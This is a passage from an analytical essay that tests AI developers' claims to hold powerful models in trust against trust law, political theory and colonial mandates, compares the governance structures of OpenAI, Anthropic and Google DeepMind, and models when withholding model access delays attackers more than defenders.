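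The rule therefore works by removing temptation. Courts don't try to find out how hard a trustee bargained for the beneficiary, because they rarely can. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a beneficiary can cancel a deal in which the trustee bought trust property, even if the trustee acted in good faith and paid a fair price. Lawyers call this the "no further inquiry" rule. According to the Oklahoma Bar Journal (2026), Oklahoma's new trust code also puts into statute the rule that a trustee cannot profit from the position, even without a breach.

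Under exceptions to the rule, a trustee can take a reasonable fee and can make a deal that the settlor, a court or the beneficiary has approved. Some lawyers think the rule is still too strict. John Langbein of Yale argued in 2005 that a trustee should be able to defend a conflicted deal by proving that it was in the beneficiary's best interest, because the strict rule also blocks deals that would leave everyone better off. His argument is strongest where good records exist and a court can check the price, and weaker where only the trustee knows the facts, as is usually the case when a developer says its own model is dangerous.

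Courts are no better at judging a trustee's motives than outsiders are at judging an AI company's. Trust law avoids this problem by taking away the trustee's gain, so nobody needs to know the motive. No major AI company works under such a rule. A company that simply claims to be a steward keeps its gain, so outsiders still have reason to doubt its motives.

### Who can remove a trustee

Under the Uniform Trust Code, the settlor, a fellow trustee or a beneficiary can ask a court to remove a trustee, and the court can act on its own initiative. The grounds include a serious breach of trust, trustees who cannot work together, and persistent failure to run the trust effectively. The court can also remove a trustee who has done nothing wrong if all the main beneficiaries ask for it, removal serves them best and does not defeat an important purpose of the trust, and a suitable replacement is available.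 According to the comments published by the Kansas Judicial Council, several small breaches can add up to a serious one, and refusing to give beneficiaries information can be enough.

The rules for removing a trustee vary between states. Utah Code's *Removal of trustee* (2025) lets only "qualified" beneficiaries apply for removal, broadly those who are receiving something from the trust or are next in line. A bill in the Hawaii House of Representatives would let the attorney general seek to remove a charity's trustee. ACTEC Foundation's *Removal of Trustees* notes that some trustees can be removed without going to court, because the trust's own terms may provide for removal and some statutes allow it when the settlor and all the beneficiaries agree. Under all these rules, a trustee can be removed without consenting.

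### Power as a trust

John Locke, in *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), used the idea of a trust to explain why rulers do not own their power. People give up some of their freedom to a government so that it will protect them, and that purpose limits its power. If rulers plainly neglect or oppose that purpose, they forfeit their power and it returns to the people who gave it, who may place it elsewhere.

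Locke still thought rulers needed discretion, because no legislature can foresee everything. He called this discretion prerogative, the power to act for the public good where the law is silent, and sometimes against the law. But he repeated an old saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to liberty. People let a good ruler act without limits, and a worse successor then claims the same freedom as a right. For the same reason, a company's good record under its present managers is a poor argument for giving it unlimited discretion.

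The weak point in Locke's theory is enforcement. He says there may be no judge on earth to decide whether a ruler has misused prerogative, and that the people can then only "appeal to heaven", which in practice meant rebellion. The beneficiary of a legal trust can go to court, which is much easier than rebelling.

Edmund Burke applied the idea to the East India Company in *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783*. The Company had a royal charter that gave it a monopoly on British trade with Asia. By Burke's figures, it also commanded 60,000 soldiers, collected seven million pounds a year, and ruled 30 million people. Charles James Fox had proposed a bill to transfer its government of India to commissioners, and opponents said this would violate the Company's chartered rights.

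Burke conceded that the East India Company's rights were real and honestly paid for. But he argued that nobody is born with political power over others, or with a privilege that shuts others out. Both depart from natural equality, so their holders ought to use them for the benefit of the people affected. That makes the holders trustees, and Burke thought accountability was essential to any trust. The Company was accountable to Parliament because Parliament had granted its power. Burke said Parliament had no right to sell its duties along with its authority.

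Burke thought abuse justified taking the power back only if the matter was important and the abuse was great, habitual and incurable in the Company as it stood. He also accepted that Parliament would have to justify itself by how it used that power. Many of Fox's opponents suspected that the commissioners would hand out Indian jobs to his friends, and the House of Lords defeated the bill that month.

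Burke's argument applies best to privileges that a state grants, such as patents. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers needs much less from the state, mainly the ordinary protection of property and trade secrets. The developer can fairly say that Parliament, or Congress, never gave it the model. To apply his argument to this case, Burke would have to rely on his broader premise that anyone who shuts others out of something important owes them a justification, and many defenders of private property reject that premise.

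Burke's scheme also has a gap. He wanted the Company to answer to Parliament for its treatment of Indians, but no Indian could vote for Parliament. In *Speech in Commons on India, 1783*, an extract from the same address, he complains that the young Englishmen who governed India had no more social contact with its people than if they had stayed in England, but most members of Parliament had no more contact with Indians than these men did.

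### The case against self-appointed trustees

*Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations* called the well-being of people in the former German and Ottoman territories "a sacred trust of civilization". It described them as "peoples not yet able to stand by themselves" and entrusted their guardianship to "advanced nations" willing to accept it. A permanent commission examined the guardians' annual reports and advised the League's Council.

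Supporters presented this arrangement as the opposite of imperialism, and it did improve on annexation. Its terms banned the slave trade in some territories, and governments had to explain their actions in public. Iraq became independent in 1932, although Britain kept air bases there. But critics could identify failures in almost every part of the arrangement.

The beneficiaries had little say in who their guardians were. Article 22 made the inhabitants' wishes "a principal consideration" only for some former Ottoman communities. An American commission that toured Syria in 1919 found that most people there wanted independence or, failing that, American or British help, and strongly opposed French rule. France got the mandate anyway and sent troops into Damascus in 1920.

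The guardians also profited. Britain, Australia and New Zealand jointly held the mandate for Nauru, a small Pacific island rich in phosphate, and owned the business that mined it. They sold the phosphate to their own farmers for less than the world price. Under the rule in Keech v Sandford, a trustee would have had to give up those gains. Nauru became independent in 1968 and sued Australia at the International Court of Justice in 1989. Australia settled in 1993 for A$107 million.

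Article 22 contained no procedure for removing a guardian and set no end date for any mandate. Guardianship of the former Ottoman communities would last until they were "able to stand alone", but the text named nobody to decide when that was. South Africa kept control of South West Africa, now Namibia, until 1990, although the United Nations General Assembly had voted to end its mandate in 1966. Locke had warned against confusing political power with the power of parents, which lasts only until their children can reason for themselves. Article 22 confused the two by placing whole peoples under "tutelage". Children grow up at a fairly predictable age, but there is no such age for a people, so a guardian who benefits from staying can always decide that they are not ready.

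The steel manufacturer Andrew Carnegie made a similar claim for the rich. He wrote in an 1889 essay that a wealthy man should live modestly, provide for his family and treat the rest of his money as a trust fund for the community. Such a man would be a trustee for the poor, "doing for them better than they would or could do for themselves". Carnegie meant it, and paid for about 2,500 libraries. But he chose the beneficiaries, the purposes and the amounts, and nobody could remove him. In 1892 his company cut wages at its Homestead steelworks and sent in armed guards when the workers resisted, and several people died in the fighting. The workers might well have preferred higher wages to libraries. The clergyman William Jewett Tucker had objected in 1891 that Carnegie was trying to substitute charity for justice.

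John Stuart Mill objected to paternalism, the practice of overriding people's choices for their own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society may use force on a person only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". People usually know far more about their own circumstances than anyone who wants to manage them. But Mill, who had worked for the East India Company for 35 years, excluded what he called backward societies from his principle, on much the same grounds as the drafters of Article 22.

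Mill's principle does not rule out most access restrictions, because a developer who fears hackers is trying to protect other people. His discussion of poisons is more relevant, because poisons have innocent uses as well as murderous ones, so any limit on their sale also burdens honest buyers. Mill opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, since that would always cost money and sometimes make the poison impossible to get. He preferred a register in which the seller recorded the buyer's name and address, the amount and the stated purpose. In AI terms, he would have chosen hosted access with good records over vetted access. He assumed that catching poisoners afterwards is good enough, which becomes less plausible as the harm from a single misuse grows.

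### Duties without an appointment

A developer can answer all of this by saying that it is responsible for the technology even though nobody appointed it. A farmer who ploughs up an unexploded bomb did not ask to be responsible for it, but he shouldn't leave it by the road or sell it to a stranger. Anyone who controls something dangerous has to take reasonable care with it. On this view, Szilard was right to worry about the chain reaction, whether or not anyone had authorised him to.

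I think this answer is correct, but it justifies much less than a trustee's general authority over what happens to a technology.

Trust law distinguishes trustees from owners. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a trustee whom a court has removed, but who still holds the property, keeps a trustee's duties and has only the powers needed to protect the property until a successor takes over. A bill in the Hawaii House of Representatives similarly lets someone whom a settlor has named as trustee, but who does not want the job, act to preserve the property as long as they decline the position within a reasonable time. Both people can keep the property safe temporarily but cannot decide who should enjoy it.

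Locke reached a similar conclusion about emergencies. He thought it right to pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire spreading from next door, even if the law forbids it. But where the law gave no direction, he allowed rulers to act only until the legislature could conveniently meet to deal with the matter.

A duty of care therefore supports guarding a model's weights against theft, testing the model, warning people it could harm, and delaying release while nobody else is in a position to decide. It does not give the developer a right to govern, for example by deciding for years which countries' hospitals get protection, or by stopping other people from building similar models. Whether anyone may hold that kind of power without democratic authority is a separate question.

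The line between trustee and owner is not always clear, because a developer that gives a dangerous tool to some defenders and not others is already deciding who gets protection. It can still choose on grounds that an impartial person would accept, such as how many people depend on a piece of software, rather than favoring its best customers. Unlike the farmer, a developer also built the dangerous thing, usually in the hope of profit. Its duty of care began before it had anything to release, and may have included not building the model at all.

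### Companies as fiduciaries

A fiduciary is anyone the law requires to act loyally for another person, such as a trustee, doctor, lawyer or company director. Benthall and Shekman give two common justifications for these duties. One is that clients are vulnerable, because they hand power over their bodies or money to somebody who knows more than they do. The other, an economic one, is that nobody can write a contract that covers everything an expert might do, so the law fills the gaps with a general duty of loyalty.

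Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed in the 2010s that online companies should count as "information fiduciaries". Companies such as Facebook and Google know a great deal about their users, who know very little about them, and they encourage users to trust them. Balkin argued that these companies should therefore owe users duties of care and loyalty, similar to a doctor's but narrower. A company could still make money from personal data and show advertisements, but could not use the data to manipulate or betray its users.

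Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the directors of these companies are already fiduciaries for someone else. Under Delaware law, which governs the many large American companies incorporated there, directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders. Facebook earned nearly all its money by keeping people's attention and selling it to advertisers, so its directors could not fully serve both users and shareholders. Khan and Pozen also feared that the comforting language of trust would draw attention away from stronger remedies, such as breaking up dominant companies or restricting their business models.

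Balkin replied that directors must always obey the law while they pursue profit, so a statute that created duties to users would take priority. That deals with the legal conflict, but the financial incentive to do the minimum would remain. The European Union's Data Governance Act goes further for data intermediaries, which help people control the use of their data. According to Benthall and Shekman, it requires these businesses to act in those people's best interests and forbids them to use the data for anything else. Like the rule in Keech v Sandford, this ban removes the conflicting source of profit, so it also answers much of Khan and Pozen's objection.

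*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) extends the idea to AI developers. Lange argues that control over someone's interests is not enough to create a fiduciary duty, since employers have that control over workers without being their fiduciaries. The developer must also have undertaken to act for the other person, and that person must reasonably rely on the undertaking. In Lange's view, companies meet these conditions by designing assistants that seem attentive and encourage people to depend on them for months. The duties could then apply even if a company disclaims them in its terms of service.

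This argument is hard to apply to a company that withholds a model. Lange's beneficiaries are individual users, whereas a stewardship claim is about the public, including people who have never used the company's products. A user's interests can conflict with the public's. A security firm that already pays for the company's models might benefit greatly from the restricted one, so loyalty to that customer would favour giving it access, while the safety of everyone else might favour refusing. A public promise to withhold a model for everyone's protection does look like an undertaking, but the public probably does not rely on it as a patient relies on a doctor.

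### A checklist for stewardship claims

The table turns these rules into five tests of a developer's claim to hold a technology in trust. A restriction that fails all five can still prevent a disaster. The requirement for an end date draws less on trust law than the other tests do, because charitable trusts can last indefinitely. It comes mainly from the colonial mandates, whose guardians could decide for themselves that their work was unfinished.

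| Test | What a trustee faces | What a developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Named beneficiaries | Beneficiaries a court can identify, or a charitable purpose | A group or purpose specific enough for outsiders to show that the developer neglected it |
| A ban on self-dealing | Loss of any profit that nobody authorised | Independent approval of what it earns from the restriction, and no favours for its own products or investors |
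| An account rendered | A duty to inform beneficiaries and answer their requests | Regular public reports on who has access, whom it refused and why |
| A power of removal | A court that can appoint somebody else | An outside body that can overrule or replace the people who decide |
| An end date | The end of the trust's term or purpose, where it has one | A date, or an event that the developer cannot postpone by itself |

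## Can anyone enforce AI companies' promises to serve humanity?

OpenAI wrote in its April 2018 Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A person owed this kind of duty can normally sue a fiduciary who neglects it. Humanity can't sue, and the Charter is a policy statement that OpenAI's managers wrote and can rewrite, so any legal force behind the promise has to come from charity law. Anthropic's similar promise rests on corporate law and a private trust. Google DeepMind, a division of Google, has neither arrangement, so comparing the three companies shows what these structures add.

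### OpenAI's charity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit corporation registered in Delaware and based in California. Its original certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates a company, committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". This is the closest any of the three developers has come to a binding promise about access, but the words "when applicable" gave the directors almost complete discretion. In 2020 OpenAI replaced the commitment with the broader purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

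A charity's directors may not run it for private gain. As with a charitable trust, the state attorney general enforces their duties and can ask a court to remove directors or recover assets. The attorneys general of Delaware and California both have this authority in OpenAI's case. Members of the public usually cannot sue to enforce these duties.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped what investors could earn from it. OpenAI's nonprofit board still controlled the subsidiary, and on November 17, 2023, it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. He returned four days later. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) attributes his return to an employee revolt and investor pressure, and notes that most of the directors who had removed him then left.

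OpenAI's board had the legal right to fire Altman. But nearly all of the company's staff threatened to resign, and Microsoft had offered them jobs, so the directors risked being left in charge of a company with almost no employees. Any body that controls an AI company by choosing its directors, including Anthropic's trust, has the same weakness.

### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose) and ending the charity's control of it. Former employees and law professors asked the two attorneys general to stop the plan. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would stay in control, and it completed the restructuring that October. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company, a stake then worth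 about $130 billion, and Microsoft received about 27 per cent. The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' returns.

The attorneys general obtained several conditions in exchange for not objecting:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh shareholders' profits.
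- The foundation's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- OpenAI must tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about major changes to its governance.

Defenders of the deal point out that OpenAI had planned to escape the charity's control and ended up with conditions that state officials can enforce. Critics reply that the charity gave up its claim to all profits above the caps. They also doubt that the charity will restrain the company, because seven of the charity's eight directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed. The exception was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. The charity also has a financial conflict, because most of its wealth is in the company's shares and holding back a profitable model would cost it money.

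### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million and later started a rival AI company. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, its president, Greg Brockman, and Altman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. According to Michigan Public (2026), he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion into the foundation. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

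OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had donated without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce. They also argued that he had sued too late. He had three years to bring a claim, but his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to end the case over timing, because the sides disagreed about facts that a jury should decide.

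The trial ended on May 18, 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took about two hours to find unanimously that Musk had missed the deadline. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that their verdict was only advisory, but the judge agreed with it, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. The Miami Herald reported that the judge told him in court that an appeal might be hard to win, because whether he had missed the deadline was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

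As a result, no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose. The case shows how hard it is for a private person to get a ruling on that question, even one with a founder's knowledge and great wealth. An attorney general is much better placed, since California's has ten years to bring such a case and doesn't need to have donated anything. But both attorneys general accepted the restructuring about seven months before the verdict, so they are unlikely to challenge it now unless OpenAI breaks the conditions.

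### Anthropic's duty to balance

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation and is not controlled by a charity. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, lists three things its directors must balance: shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public benefit, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

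Anthropic chose its stated purpose and can reword it. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic promised in 2021 to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" and later switched to the "long term benefit" wording. OpenAI has made bigger changes to the mission in its tax filings, including dropping the word "safely" in the filing for 2024.

Delaware law gives the public no way to enforce the balancing duty. Directors owe it to the corporation and its stockholders, and only stockholders can sue over it. In an unlisted company, those suing must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth of stock is enough if that is less than 2 per cent. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, so a campaign group could now qualify to sue by buying $2 million worth of them.

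Winning a lawsuit would be much harder. Directors with no conflict of interest satisfy the duty if they make an informed decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. Nearly any considered decision about a model would pass. The law also requires the company to report on the public benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders.

Anthropic recognised most of these limits itself. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it wrote that the public benefit form allows directors to balance public interests against profit but does not make them "directly accountable to other stakeholders". Anthropic created the trust to fill this gap.

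### The trust and the founders' share

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The share pays nothing, and Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested. At first, the trustees chose one of the five directors, and they were to choose three over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

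By early October 2026 the trust was entitled to fill four of seven board seats. It had left one empty, so its appointees held three of the six occupied seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could generally break a tie. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

When Anthropic filed, its four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was vacant (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

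A company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders holds another special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters. This lets the founders elect the directors whom the trust does not choose and decide almost every other shareholder vote. Selling more stock to the public does not dilute their vote. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

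Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast this vote (Wise, *Anthropic IPO Live*, 2026). If no four agree, the vote follows the split among public shareholders. Anthropic justified the arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This claim is about stewardship of the whole company, a role to which the founders appointed themselves.

Outsiders have long disagreed about whether anyone can override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the thresholds, so outsiders could not tell whether a few big investors might reach them.

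In early October 2026, loops found no provision in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation for overriding the trust, and concluded that any such provision must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the October filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders get their own class of shares, which can vote only on limited matters. On this reading, the trust can restrain the founders only while the staff support it. OpenAI's board depended on staff support in a similar way in 2023.

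The trust also lacks an independent enforcer. It serves a purpose rather than named beneficiaries who could sue, and Anthropic is not a charity that an attorney general supervises. According to the 2023 legal account, the company and some large, long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust agreement. The parties best placed to act against a trustee who neglected the public are therefore the ones the trust is supposed to hold in check.

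Anthropic defends the structure by arguing that people with no shares in the company will be better judges than investors when a decision affects the whole world. Having no shares is a real advantage, because a trustee loses no money by voting for a director willing to delay a product. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepts that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but warns that it concentrates authority in a small group.

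Other critics look at who the trustees are. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) objects that a trust speaking for humanity includes the head of a leading national security think tank. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, makes the general complaint that "Anthropic's mission needs machinery."

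### Google DeepMind without a trust

When Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never published the members' names. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting one. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary Delaware corporation, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the shareholder votes.

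In 2018 Google publicly pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. Employees could protest, but no outside official or trustee had to approve the change.

Google's arrangement is easy to understand because Alphabet's directors are clearly not humanity's trustees. Compared with Google's, OpenAI's structure adds state officials who can sue and a committee that can halt a release, and Anthropic's adds a group without shares that picks most of the directors. All three arrangements fall well short of imposing a trustee's duties.

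| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | Humanity, through a charitable purpose | Humanity, as one of three interests to balance | Alphabet and its shareholders |
| Self-dealing | Charity law forbids private gain from the foundation, but investors and staff profit from the company | Trustees have no financial stake; founders and investors profit | Directors may not enrich themselves at the company's expense |
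| Account | Public tax filings; notice to Delaware of major governance changes | Reports to stockholders at least every two years; public company filings | Public company filings |
| Removal | A court can remove the foundation's directors at an attorney general's request | The trust can remove the directors it elects; trustees choose their own successors | Shareholders, with the founders holding about half the votes |
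| End date | None | None for the trust; the founders' share lapses when too few remain | None |

### Do these promises cover access?

Suppose a hospital group in Kenya asks for a restricted model to find flaws in its own software, and the developer refuses.

At OpenAI, the foundation's safety committee can block a release, but the 2025 conditions do not require it to order one. An attorney general could argue that denying the hospitals access betrays a charity meant to benefit all of humanity. OpenAI would answer that denying access protects humanity. A purpose that broad can justify either decision, so a court would have little reason to overrule the directors.

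According to Popular AI's account of the filing, Anthropic's trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The certificate that loops examined entitled them to notice before the company transferred a sufficiently capable model, so they could try to stop the transfer through their directors. They had no equivalent right to hear about the people Anthropic turned away. A shareholder with $2 million in stock could claim that the board had ignored the hospitals' interests, but the board would probably win by showing that it had considered them.

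The powers that most directly affect access can therefore block a model's release, but none of them gives excluded users a right to use it. This makes sense if the main danger is a reckless release, but it gives no protection against a developer that withholds too much, or that withholds a model for commercial reasons while claiming to do so for safety.

The law against deception applies more broadly at all three companies. Consumer protection officials can sue a company that misleads its customers, and investors who lose money because of a false statement can sue for damages. If a developer's internal records showed that it had invented a safety reason for a restriction, either might have a case. A court could then fine the company or order it to compensate investors, but would not normally order it to give the hospitals the model.

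## When does holding a technology back reduce harm?

A developer can have sincere motives and strong legal duties and still withhold a technology without reducing harm. Whether withholding works depends mostly on how soon the people the developer fears could get the same capability elsewhere, and on what everyone else does in the meantime. American secrecy about carbon may have hindered German reactor work in 1940, but far wider secrecy after 1945 did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb within four years.

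### Information hazards and marginal risk

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. Some of these hazards lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. Others lie in a general idea, which may be all a capable reader needs. Attention hazards can also arise when someone points out which of many public facts are dangerous.

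Withholding works much better on data, like the carbon measurement, than on ideas, like the chain reaction. An AI model's weights are data too, but a company that announces it has a model too dangerous to release also tells its rivals that such a model is possible. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that what is being hidden is valuable.

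Bostrom catalogued hazards but did not try to say when the benefits of restriction outweigh its harms. He thought the best response was often to do nothing, since ignorance has dangers of its own. He also noted that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

In 2020 Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) summarises two of their factors as whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether defenders can absorb it and deploy a fix. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because someone can usually repair the software. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming the same about AI research, since some misuses of AI cannot be patched.

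Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that marginal risk is the right measure for open models. Suppose five in every hundred amateur hackers could break into a company's network with a search engine and older AI models, and six could with a new model. The marginal risk is one extra break-in per hundred hackers, even if all six use the new model.

Marginal risk also depends on who the user is. A spy agency that has already stolen a model gains nothing when the developer publishes it, while a teenager with no other source gains a lot. An average over both would hide who gains from publication, which is the main thing a developer needs to know.

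### Whom a restriction delays

Commey's paper models these differences mathematically, using three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a restricted AI model, imitate it by training another model on its answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign equivalent. Distributed defenders are the many independent software maintainers and organisations that protect their own systems, and they often lack these means of access. Opportunists are attackers with few resources who use whatever is easy to get.

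Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a steady rate, λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years. The baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries (λS) and 0.70 for defenders (λD), which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Commey chose these rates to illustrate the method and did not estimate them from data.

The next step is to add up the time each group spends with the capability, counting later years for less at a discount rate ρ. Permanent access from today is worth 1/ρ years. Access that begins after a wait of T years is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaging over every possible wait gives a group's expected access under restriction:

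A = ∫₀^∞ λe^(−λT) × (e^(−ρT)/ρ) dT = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

This quantity always rises with λ. Restriction therefore leaves adversaries with more access than defenders exactly when λS exceeds λD, whatever the discount rate.

With a discount rate of 0.1, each year counts for about 10 per cent less than the one before, and immediate release would give everyone 10 discounted years of access. Under restriction, adversaries can expect 0.95/(0.1 × 1.05), or 9.05 years, and defenders 0.70/(0.1 × 0.80), or 8.75. Adversaries lose 0.95 years and defenders lose 1.25, so the restriction delays the wrong group more. At Commey's own discount rate of 0.35, adversaries still get more access than defenders, with 2.09 years compared to 1.90.

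A policymaker may care more about access at a particular date. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Release would make access certain, so it would raise the group's chance of having the capability by that amount. At one year, the increase is 0.39 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.50 for defenders. Opportunists have almost no substitutes in Commey's model, so their increase is close to 1.

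| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Discounted years of access under restriction, out of 10 | Share of the capability that release adds at one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 9.05 | 0.39 |
| Distributed defenders | 1.43 years | 8.75 | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | Very long | Close to 0 | Nearly 1 |

### Why faster adversaries do not settle the matter

These figures measure who gains access, but harm depends on what each group does with it. So although defenders gain more than the attackers who matter most, the figures don't establish that the developer should publish.

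Suppose that a unit of capability prevents as much harm in a defender's hands as it causes in a sophisticated adversary's. Release gives defenders 0.50 units and sophisticated adversaries 0.39, so it has a net benefit of 0.11 before counting opportunists. Opportunists gain almost a full unit, and if that unit does even 11 per cent as much harm as it would in a sophisticated adversary's hands, the net benefit disappears.

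The capability may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but each adversary can do five times as much with the model as a defender can. Release then helps adversaries slightly more at one year (0.68, against 0.61 for defenders), even though restriction delays defenders far more than adversaries.

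Because nobody can take back published weights, Commey also adds a one-time penalty for release. If that penalty or the harm from opportunists is large enough, restriction is better no matter how quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. If both are small and the wider benefits of access are large, release can be better even when those adversaries are slow to find them.

Commey then compared four policies over 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

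- Publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them.
- A defender-first window followed by publication was best in 31.3 per cent.
- Lasting controlled access was best in 18.3 per cent.
- Publishing with minimal restrictions was best in 6.8 per cent.

These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access was best in 7.7 per cent of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3 per cent with wider ones.

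Controlled access was best in 2.5 per cent of combinations when misuse by opportunists was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 per cent when it was in the highest. The speed of sophisticated adversaries had a smaller effect, moving the share from 25.3 to 12.9 per cent. On these assumptions, opportunists are a stronger reason to restrict access than the hostile states that developers and governments tend to cite.

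A safeguard that experts can remove may still be worth having because it can stop opportunists. In the baseline case, Commey assumes that default safeguards on published weights stop 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse, stop no sophisticated adversaries, and reduce defenders' useful output by 13 per cent. Both percentages are guesses, but a developer could measure them.

### The odds of a useful head start

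Most developers that restrict a model for safety give it to some defenders first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, rather than planning to keep it from everyone forever. Software security has long used a similar arrangement called responsible disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes later, so that the maker can release a patch first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual delay at 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

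Responsible disclosure only protects people if attackers don't find the flaw independently before the patch is ready. A defender-first window, in which chosen defenders get access to an AI model before its public release, has a similar weakness because attackers may obtain a substitute model. Commey counts a window as successful if the defenders have working protection in place before sophisticated adversaries get a substitute and before the public release. Defenders therefore need to install patches in that time as well as find flaws.

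Let defenders finish at rate μ and let the window last τ years. The chance that they finish at about time t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute by then is e^(−λS·t). Multiplying the two and adding up over the window gives:

P = ∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) × e^(−λS·t) dt = μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The fraction μ/(μ + λS) is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries in a race with no deadline. The term in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

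Suppose defenders take six months on average (μ = 2), adversaries find substitutes at Commey's baseline rate of 0.95, and the window lasts six months. The race factor is 0.68 and the deadline factor is 0.77, so the window succeeds about 52 per cent of the time. Adversaries find a substitute first in about 25 per cent of cases, and the window closes before either side finishes in the remaining 23 per cent.

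Doubling the window to a year raises the chance of success to 64 per cent, while doubling the defenders' speed instead raises it to 74 per cent. If the defenders don't get faster, no window can raise the chance above 68 per cent, because adversaries keep searching the whole time. Developers usually announce how long a window will last and whom it includes, but this calculation suggests they should put at least as much effort into helping those people test and install patches.

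In Commey's harsher example, defenders take two years on average and adversaries take three months. A one-year window then succeeds only 11 per cent of the time, and an unlimited window would barely raise that rate.

### A race between patch and exploit

Landolt and colleagues model the same kind of window in more detail, as a game with three players. An AI company first chooses how many weeks to keep a new model from attackers. A defender and an attacker then race for 48 weeks over one or more software flaws. The defender has the new model from the start, while the attacker has the previous generation until the window closes.

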